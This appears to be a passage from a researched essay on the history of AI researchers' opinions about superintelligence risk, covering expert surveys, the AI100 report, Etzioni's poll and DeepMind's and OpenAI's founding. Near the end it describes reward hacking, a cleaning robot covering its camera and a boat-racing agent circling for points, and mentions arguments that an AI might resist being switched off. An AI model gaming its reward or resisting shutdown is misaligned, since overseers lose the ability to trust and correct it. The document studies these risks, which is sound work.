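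In the comments under the post, a reader objected that people who expect great things of AI are more likely to become AI researchers, so their belief proves little. Alexander replied that this was fine as long as the same critics didn't also reject outsiders as ignorant, because "otherwise you've successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another reader answered that both groups might well be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is logically correct, but it leaves no alternative to examining the arguments, which neither the journalists who listed sceptics nor Alexander, who listed believers, had discussed at much length.

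Alexander thought the two camps mostly agreed. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and was probably the best-known sceptic, had said that people should think about the danger and establish guidelines even if it was very unlikely and very far off. Horvitz had compared the fear of existing programs taking over the world to expecting a kite to turn into a jumbo jet, but he also thought the stakes were high enough to justify some work on small risks. On Alexander's reading, they disagreed with Bostrom about how soon to start preparing. This overstates the agreement a little, because thinking that a handful of people should look into a remote possibility is different from thinking it may be the most important problem in the world.

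### The Stanford report

Horvitz wanted to repeat the 2009 exercise every few years for at least a century, and he and his wife Mary gave Stanford University the money for it. His founding memo, *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), proposes 18 topics, including the loss of control of AI systems. He asked whether a dangerous superintelligence was possible, how it might arise and what people could do to prevent it. He treated these as open questions, though he wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". Under another heading, he asked whether such anxiety might slow or stop valuable AI research.

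The first report covered much less of this than the memo might suggest. The organisers asked a panel of 17 to describe how AI would affect life in a typical North American city by 2030. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, 2016) found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It called the "frightening, futurist portrayals" in films and novels fictional, and said that a race of superhuman robots was not "on the horizon or probably even possible".

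The first statement is about the next fifteen years and is fairly modest. "Probably even possible" is a much larger claim, and the panellists gave no argument for it there. Like the 2009 panel, they discussed the danger as something out of films. A reader of Bostrom could agree that Hollywood's robots were fictional and still wonder whether his argument was sound.

Five of the 17 panellists, including Etzioni and the chairman, Peter Stone, had sat on the 2009 panel. Four of the seven people on the committee that appointed them had also sat on it. The other 12 panellists were a broader group than the 2009 panel, with specialists in law, economics and urban development as well as computer scientists such as Brooks. No panellist came from Bostrom's institute or Yudkowsky's.

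Two years later, Grosz and Stone (2018) explained in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* that the panel had deliberately given little weight to positions it considered "excessively optimistic or pessimistic". They wanted a sober assessment by "the people at the heart of technological developments in AI". But the public wanted to know, among other things, whether the pessimism was excessive. If a panel discounts pessimistic views from the start, its later lack of concern isn't an independent finding.

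The panellists could be optimistic about subjects they knew well. They expected self-driving vehicles to become commonplace soon and traffic jams and parking problems to become obsolete within the fifteen years they were considering, and nobody called these predictions futurism. Grosz and Stone also wrote that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction", because each application needed its own methods and years of specialised work. This was a fair description of most products in 2018, but by 2023 a single chatbot could translate, write programs and answer questions about medicine.

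Journalists used the report much as they had used Ng. GeekWire set the worries of Hawking and Musk against the committee's view that there was no cause for immediate concern. The organisers continued to present their experts' position inside the field as an advantage, recommending AI100's second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), to readers for its "insider's" perspective. Some of the insiders' priorities have since changed. Horvitz, Stone and Sheila McIlraith, who had all served on the 2009 panel, later wrote a paper with Vincent Conitzer on priorities for AI. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024) called for research into why AI models sometimes gain abilities suddenly as they grow, and for work on keeping such systems under human oversight.

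### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter by polling researchers. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it selects for important contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. The fellows read Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and said when they thought "we will achieve" it.

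Eighty of them replied, or 41%. The percentages below come from AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, and the numbers of people follow from them.

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under a title saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. The poll had no question about threats. He reached his conclusion by treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which covered the answers of 74 of the 80 fellows, and then assuming that nobody regards something beyond that horizon as a threat. The poll supports neither step. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and feared it would kill everyone had to choose the same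 answer as one who expected it in 2500 and looked forward to it.

Russell was one of the 54 who had told Etzioni "more than 25 years," and he then found his answer in an article arguing that people like him were not worried. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, wrote a reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Bostrom's case had never depended on superintelligence being imminent. Bostrom had written in the book that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near or that anyone could predict its date. He even thought that the experts in the survey he had run with Vincent Müller, which did ask about harm, gave too little probability to late dates.

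Dafoe and Russell compared the reasoning to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away. Etzioni had also complained that pessimistic forecasters forget the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors. Dafoe and Russell replied that this was like accusing engineers who study nuclear meltdowns of forgetting that power stations produce electricity.

They joked that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That summarizes the table better than he did, though not perfectly, because a person can expect something without thinking it inevitable. If the poll showed anything about Bostrom's argument, it showed that three-quarters of these senior researchers accepted its first premise, that people will one day build a superintelligence. In the 1990s Moravec's colleagues had talked of centuries, but Etzioni's form didn't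 let researchers say whether they still expected it to take that long.

Etzioni had also printed a remark by an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. Dafoe and Russell called the article an *ad hominem* attack. In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni said he should not have quoted the remark and that he had apologised to Bostrom, who accepted. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still described his poll as "unique data" on the risk of AI, and he did not answer the main objection, that he had used answers about dates to report on danger. He wrote only that "time will tell" about the "details and the intricacies" on which they differed.

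Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, mentions in his survey *AI Risk Skepticism* that Etzioni, one of Bostrom's critics, was himself an early leader in AI safety. In 1994 Etzioni and Daniel Weld published a paper on how to stop software agents from doing harm, with a title taken from Asimov's first law of robotics. Etzioni objected to the scale of Bostrom's claims and the publicity they were getting, but evidently not to the general topic.

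### A paper on malevolent AI

Yampolskiy thought that sceptics with a background in AI research often had the wrong expertise. He argued that most AI researchers specialise in something like computer vision and know no more about the safety of a superintelligent machine than an expert on cement knows about where to put a building's emergency exits. He also thought they had a conflict of interest because their salaries and reputations depend on AI research going ahead, and he compared the industry's reassurances with those of tobacco companies.

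Both points have some merit, but his alternative has the same weakness as the Stanford panel's. People seldom make a career of AI safety unless they already believe that AI is dangerous. The "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community" that he says sceptics reject is therefore agreement among people who mostly joined because they already held that view. His labels are also no gentler than the other side's. He lists insults that critics have used, such as "AI weenies" and "fearmongers", but calls the more extreme critics "deniers", by analogy with climate change deniers.

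Yampolskiy also gives rare testimony about researchers' concern over funding. In 2016 he and Federico Pistono published a paper on how somebody might deliberately build a malevolent AI. He says some senior researchers then contacted them, concerned about what such a publication might do to the development and funding of AI research. He doesn't name the researchers or say how many there were, and he tells the story to show how strong the paper's argument was. The account gives only his side, and the researchers may also have had objections that he left out. Even so, it fits the worry in Horvitz's memo that public anxiety could slow AI research, which a researcher could share whether or not she thought Yampolskiy was right.

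## What researchers say in surveys and interviews

By 2016 several people had told the public what AI researchers thought about superhuman machines, but few of them had asked many researchers. When researchers answered anonymously, they were more worried and more divided than those statements suggested. As early as 1972, about half of those who answered Michie's question about a "takeover" by intelligent machines called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016) cite this result in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which reports their own survey.

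They also published some results from a 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, where the organisers polled the audience. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 thought they never would. The audience included many prominent researchers and all the living participants in the original workshop. The scepticism about dates on Horvitz and Selman's panel, which met three years later, therefore probably reflected senior opinion fairly well.

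### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Nick Bostrom sent their questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of them (31%) answered. They avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because these would have associated the survey with one camp. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents estimated the years by which the chance of such a machine existing would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming no disaster interrupted science. They then assumed that it existed and assigned probabilities to five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

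| Group | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| Two AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |
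| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 18% |

The bottom row drew criticism. Etzioni complained in 2016 that Bostrom's book cited the survey without its response rates or the wording of its questions, and relied on data from Greece. The answers from AGI conferences were a bigger problem than the Greek data, because they made up 42% of the total and people who attend these conferences mostly believe that AGI is worth pursuing now. The combined median is the same as the AGI group's, although each of the other groups gave a date eight to ten years later.

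Müller and Bostrom's summary also gives about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. The two conference groups put it at 35% and 36%, while the Greek researchers and the most cited authors put it at 19% and 21%. Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so two-thirds of the answers came from people who knew who was running the survey.

The separate rows are more useful. The most cited authors had little reason to humour Bostrom, yet a year before his book came out they put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 8% on average. Only 29 of them replied, and a few very worried people could have raised the average a lot, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the claim that only people outside the field were concerned.

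### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led a larger series. In 2016 and 2022 her team wrote to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, another big machine learning conference, and in 2023 and 2024 they added four more venues. Her team also used the term "high-level machine intelligence" but set a much higher standard, asking when unaided machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question concerned feasibility, so a machine would count even if nobody chose to use it.

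*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's pairs, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Individual answers varied widely around that year.

AI Impacts collected the fourth round of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies. They then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

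| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task barely moved in the six years to 2022, then came forward by thirteen years in little more than a year. In the meantime, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and many researchers had signed two well-publicised letters about the dangers of AI. ChatGPT was new evidence about machines. The letters weren't, but they did make it more respectable to expect a lot from machines soon. Because both developments came between the same two surveys, the survey results can't be used to separate their effects.

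The respondents also gave dates for narrower tasks, such as building a payment website or folding laundry, and these hardly changed. Across the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the expected date came forward by an average of one year, and for 11 of them it became later. These dates might have changed more if researchers had based their broader forecasts on particular results, but most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had much less room to move. Researchers may also have taken ChatGPT as evidence about the generality of AI, which forecasts for separate tasks would not reflect.

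Grace's team also described Good's feedback loop, without naming him. They asked how likely it was to be broadly correct that machines doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent chose "even chance (41-60%)" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Markoff's 2016 report that most AI researchers discounted an intelligence explosion was partly right. The median respondent had not dismissed the argument, but on a related question gave only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of matching them.

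### All tasks or all occupations

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. But the respondents' dates for the two were 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Grace's team had randomly assigned each person one of the two questions, so one group was unlikely to be much more optimistic than the other to begin with. The gap is a framing effect, in which people give very different answers to two descriptions of nearly the same thing.

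Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the two questions differed, but the questions were asked in different contexts. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably choose a later date than someone who has been thinking about "tasks" in general.

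Forecasts also depended on whether respondents supplied the year or the probability. Half estimated when the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others estimated how likely it was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the first group's answers put an even chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers.

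A futurist and a sceptic can therefore both quote the same survey correctly, the first saying that AI researchers expect human-level machines by 2047 and the second that they expect them in 2116. The surveys are a much better guide to how opinion has changed, because Grace's team has kept the questions almost identical. Even the 34-year answer from 2023 was shorter than the 37-year answer from 2022, which combined the two methods.

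### The chance of catastrophe

In 2023 the team also asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Other respondents answered a version limited to the next hundred years or one about people failing to control AI. The median for each of the three versions was 5% or 10%.

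In the fourth round the median for the general question rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean rose to 18.3%. Opinion probably did shift, but by less than the medians suggest. People tend to give round numbers when they guess at probabilities, so a small change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to something as bad as extinction, depending on the question. In 2024 the figure was 51% for the three versions together.

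When O'Donovan and colleagues put an open question to more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Portfolio points out that this is compatible with the answers above, because a person can give a disaster a 5% chance and still worry more often about other things. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

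The respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should develop over the next five years, with 34% wanting it to go faster, 29% wanting the current speed and 34% wanting it slower. Most (72%) wanted more research on safety, which is close to what researchers had endorsed in the open letter of 2015.

### Who answers the surveys

When 85% or 90% of the people invited to a survey don't reply, those who do may not be representative. Many people suspect that worried researchers are more willing to take part, which would inflate the estimates of risk. Grace responds to this concern at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Her team wrote to every author whose address they could find, offered payment, and described the subject vaguely, in 2023 as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit when they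 reached the questions about extinction.

That last figure doesn't cover people who never started the survey. Grace has a better argument about them, based on the respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents were unlikely to have joined because of a passion for AI safety, and their median estimate was also 5%. Only about a tenth of all respondents said they were particularly interested in the subject.

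This largely rebuts the charge that campaigners produced the 5% figure, but it also makes the figure less convincing as expert judgement. On the form, "very little" meant something like being unable to remember ever thinking about the subject. Someone who has thought that little about it and writes 5% may only mean that she can't rule out the outcome. Grace doubts that the forecasts are very reliable, but she thinks they matter because the survey disproves the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

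Some biases run in the other direction. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner and gave higher estimates of the risk. The fourth survey probably underrepresents employees of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts gets its names. Grace also knows of a few researchers who refused to take part because of their opinions, though she thinks such people are too few to change the results much.

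Other samples show how strongly selection can affect results. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, audience members answered an adapted version of the extinction question. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. In 2026 the charity Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former staff of the big laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and admits that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say.

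*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI experts may also include too many people who are hopeful about their own field. Results also depend heavily on who counts as an expert. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56% of the AI experts it surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compares practitioners with the public, found that only 33% of practitioners took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact.

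### Why doubts about scaling fit with earlier dates

Sceptics cite the AAAI panel's 2025 survey more than any other. Of its 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This seems to contradict the AI Impacts surveys, in which researchers had just brought their predicted dates forward by almost twenty years.

However, AAAI asked whether one method would lead to AGI, while AI Impacts asked when machines would reach it by any method. A researcher can believe that AGI needs a new idea and still expect somebody to have that idea by 2042. McCarthy gave his estimate of "five to 500 years" because he thought a new idea was needed. Researchers today may expect ideas to come faster because the field has far more people and money.

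A small poll from October 2026 shows that people who doubt scaling don't always expect a long wait for AGI. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% of them thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 22.3% thought it already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of the respondents must have thought both that AGI required a breakthrough and that it already existed or would arrive within five years. A hundred people from one online poll can't represent the field.

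"Current approaches" is also vague. When AAAI's respondents answered, companies were already training language models to work through problems step by step, which a researcher could have counted as a current approach or a new one. The survey is good evidence that most of these researchers did not believe bigger models alone would be enough, but readers can infer little from it about when they expected AGI.

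### Do researchers know what their colleagues think?

If many researchers privately took human-level machines seriously, one possible explanation for why the subject seemed disreputable for so long is pluralistic ignorance. Social psychologists use this term when people privately hold a view and wrongly think that most others don't. For example, when nobody understands a lecture, each person may take the others' silence as proof that they are following, and keep quiet to avoid being the only one to ask. In the same way, AI researchers may have kept quiet about AGI because their colleagues did.

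To test this, a survey has to ask people for their own view and for their guess at everyone else's. Neither Müller and Bostrom nor Grace's team asked for both. The NLP Community Metasurvey, run in 2022 by Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues, did. It covered natural language processing, the study of programs that handle human language, and received 480 responses in the months before ChatGPT's release. Of these, 327 came from people with at least two recent papers in the field's main venues. The organisers estimated that this was about 5% of everyone who qualified.

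Of the researchers surveyed, 57% agreed that recent research had moved the field significantly towards AGI, and 58% agreed that understanding AGI and its risks should be a priority for researchers like themselves. 36% thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a disaster this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

The respondents badly misjudged each other's views on some subjects. Only 17% believed that scaling up existing methods would solve practically every important problem in their field, but on average they guessed that 47% believed it. This is the opposite of the error that would support the silence hypothesis. Because respondents overestimated their colleagues' faith in scaling, a sceptic would have felt more isolated than an enthusiast. The organisers' summary of the results highlights misjudgements about scaling, benchmarks and the value of linguistics,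 but doesn't mention AGI or catastrophe.

The metasurvey gives the hypothesis of pluralistic ignorance little support for 2022. The support is weakest on catastrophe, where a researcher who thought a disaster plausible and guessed that most colleagues disagreed would have been right, though a large minority shared her view. There was more room for researchers to misjudge their colleagues on AGI, because a majority did think it important. The metasurvey provides no evidence about 1995 or 2005, when nobody asked these questions and pluralistic ignorance would have been more likely because researchers had so few occasions to find out what others thought.

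There is better evidence for a simpler kind of silence, in which people tell one another what they think but don't tell the public. Russell reported something like this in 2015. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while he heard the same people express fear. Coxon had just left in protest, and he was describing only two companies. But if he is right, his colleagues knew what the others thought and were worried about how they would look to outsiders.

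### What happens when someone makes the argument

Interviews can show whether researchers reject an argument after hearing it. In early 2022 Vael Gates, then at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Gates argued that an advanced machine might have unintended goals and resist being switched off, then asked them what was wrong with the argument. At some point in the interview, about 75% of the researchers said people would eventually build generally capable AI, and 22% said people never would.

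The researchers were fairly evenly split on whether each argument was valid. Those who disagreed often said that engineers would solve such problems in the normal course of building the machines, or that people have conflicting goals too. These replies addressed the arguments, unlike the eye-rolling that Legg remembered. Some months later, 51% of those who answered a follow-up said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, though some may have been polite because they were answering the person who had interviewed them.

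Gates was not famous, and the arguments were largely those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. They persuaded about half of a mostly mainstream group of researchers, who heard them in private from a courteous stranger. This suggests that the arguments had been received badly partly because of who made them and where. The other half remained unpersuaded after an hour of friendly discussion, so the source can't have been the only reason.

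Many researchers had apparently never encountered the arguments in detail. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea, central to Bostrom's book, that machines with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

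Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, and concluded that explaining them better would help. But the lack of concern could just as easily explain the unfamiliarity, since people who think a danger is imaginary seldom read about it. His result does show that many researchers who dismissed the worry weren't rejecting this particular argument, because they didn't know it.

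Opinion also depends on where people work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The company researchers can see unreleased systems, which is a reason to listen to them. But they also work for firms whose value depends on rapid progress, and they probably joined because they already expected that progress.

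### Too slow on tests, too fast on trucks

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2042, but researchers have also made shorter-term predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and compares their forecasts with those of the public and of superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

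In spring 2026, superforecasters expected machines to handle long software tasks sooner than AI experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups and members of the public when a machine would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The three groups largely agreed about the end of 2026, expecting machines to manage tasks of three to four hours by then, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened.

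The heads of the leading companies expected faster progress than any of these groups. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the panel's first results, contrasts the company heads' predictions that human-level AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029 with the experts' slower expectations. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

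Experts on that panel estimated what share of its members would say in 2030 that the scenario of very rapid progress fitted best. The average estimate was 23%. Summaries misreported this as a 23% chance of very rapid progress by 2030, and the institute later reworded its report to make clear that the experts had been forecasting their colleagues' opinions.

Researchers have also been too optimistic, mostly about physical work and whole jobs. Eighteen of the tasks in the 2016 AI Impacts survey appeared again in later rounds, and researchers gave later dates for 15 of them. Researchers in 2022 and 2023 also gave later dates than those in 2016 for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople. AI researcher was the only occupation for which they gave an earlier date.

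## How the forecasts gained entry through money, results and converts

People at conferences rolled their eyes at Legg when he helped found DeepMind in 2010, but in 2020 he told MIT Technology Review that AGI was "coming in from the cold". ChatGPT came out two years later, so it can't explain the whole change. By 2020 people who expected human-level machines had been hiring AI researchers for a decade, and other researchers had found a way to study the dangers without mentioning superintelligence.

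### Thiel, Google and OpenAI

Goertzel did some work for Peter Thiel's hedge fund in the years before his AGI book came out. He remembers being with Thiel at a San Francisco hotel one day, "trying to drum AGI into his head". Yudkowsky was also telling Thiel that AGI would kill everybody. Yudkowsky reportedly introduced Thiel to DeepMind's founders, and Thiel became one of the company's first big investors. Like Yudkowsky's institute, DeepMind could therefore start without the approval of academic reviewers, because its founders could instead persuade a rich man who already knew the subject.

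In December 2013 DeepMind described a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen image and the score, and beat a human expert at three of them. Google bought the company the next month for a reported £400 million. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. These systems were still far from human-level AI, since each trained program played a single game. But other researchers could examine the results, and a young scientist could now join a company that openly wanted AGI and publish in *Nature*. Goertzel thinks DeepMind was the first mainstream company to talk about AGI, though he says its founders did so only "now and then".

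OpenAI began in December 2015, with Musk and Thiel among its backers. Its founders wrote that it was "hard to fathom" how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much harm it could do. Sam Altman, who later ran the company, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that people had thought the founders were insane for announcing that they would work on AGI. He said an eminent scientist at a big industrial lab had privately told reporters that the founders weren't very good and that talk of AGI was ridiculous. Altman didn't name the scientist, and like Legg he has an interest in telling such a story. The ridicule can't have been universal, because Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's most successful students, left Google to join OpenAI.

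Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's research on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres attribute this history to ideology. In a 2024 paper, they group seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL, including transhumanism, singularitarianism and effective altruism (which tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers). Torres, who spent ten years in these circles, set out the argument on a podcast, Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024). The profit motive explains why Google and Microsoft invested in AGI companies, but Torres thinks it is at most half of the explanation. DeepMind's founders started the company because they already believed that superintelligence would be the most important event in history.

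The record supports much of this. Legg went back to university after reading Kurzweil, and Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Torres also claims that without these movements "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now". That is harder to accept, because Minsky and McCarthy wanted general machine intelligence long before the movements existed, and Nilsson was still calling for it in the 1990s. Gebru and Torres also accuse the movements of reviving eugenics, a serious charge about their values that has no bearing on whether anyone can build a superhuman machine.

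### A cleaning robot and a burning boat

Besides money, researchers who worried about the danger needed experiments they could run. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley proposed some in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which used an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its main example. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the paper turned the philosophical concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical research agenda.

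| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room |
| Reward hacking | Cover a mess so that it can no longer see it |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone with the sweet wrappers, because it can't ask a person about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
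| Distributional shift | Clean an office with habits it learned in a factory |

Reward hacking is closest to Bostrom's argument. The robot's designers want a clean office, but they have to reward something they can measure, such as how few messes the robot's camera sees. A robot that learns by trial and error doesn't need malice or much intelligence to exploit such a measure. It may discover that it gets the full reward when its camera is covered. If the designers instead reward it for every mess it cleans up, it can get more reward by making new messes to clean.

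In December, Jack Clark and Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described a real case involving a program that had learned to play a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that a high score meant racing well. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% higher than human players.

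Amodei and his co-authors deliberately avoided futurism. They wrote that discussing accidents did not require extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They also gave no date for human-level AI. A reviewer could therefore approve of the research while thinking Bostrom's book was nonsense. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) notes that workshops on AI safety were by then a regular part of NeurIPS, ICML and the AAAI conference.

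The translation was incomplete, because a boat in a lagoon is evidence for only part of the original argument. It shows that a badly chosen measure of success can produce absurd behaviour, but not that a more intelligent machine would resist correction or that anyone will build one soon. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociological study from 2026, describes how researchers in later experiments try to make speculative risks tangible with small-scale models, stress tests and demonstrations that a behaviour is possible. They still have to argue that what happens in a small model will happen in the world.

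Researchers were willing to study problems such as misspecified rewards, but they distrusted the community that had first raised them and made them a cause. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics considered research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, "very fringe". Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared academics' suspicion to what people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

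That community had also done little to earn their trust. When Krueger asked its members why they didn't publish in the usual places, some said they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an outside replication or audit of its main claim. Navaie coded this small sample alone and did not compare it with ordinary machine learning papers, which may have the same failing.

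### "Sparks" and a unicorn

Microsoft researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck got access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 before its release. In March 2023 they published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper of about 150 pages arguing that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete version of AGI.

The researchers mostly gave GPT-4 unusual tasks, hoping it could not have memorised the answers. They asked it to draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for diagrams, and it wrote code that produced a crude but recognisable animal. They then removed the horn from the code, and GPT-4 put a horn back in the right place. They also asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. An older model suggested balancing the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three, to spread the weight, and putting the laptop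 on top.

Critics had several reasons to object. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Outsiders could not test the version Bubeck's team had used, and the team didn't know what text OpenAI had trained it on. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked in the title of his reply whether the paper was "the End of Science", because without knowing what text a model was trained on, nobody can tell whether it has solved a problem or reproduced a known answer. The missing horn test weakens his objection a little, since few web pages can contain that exact exercise. But the team admitted that its approach was subjective and informal, and Brooks had already warned against taking a good performance as a sign of general competence.

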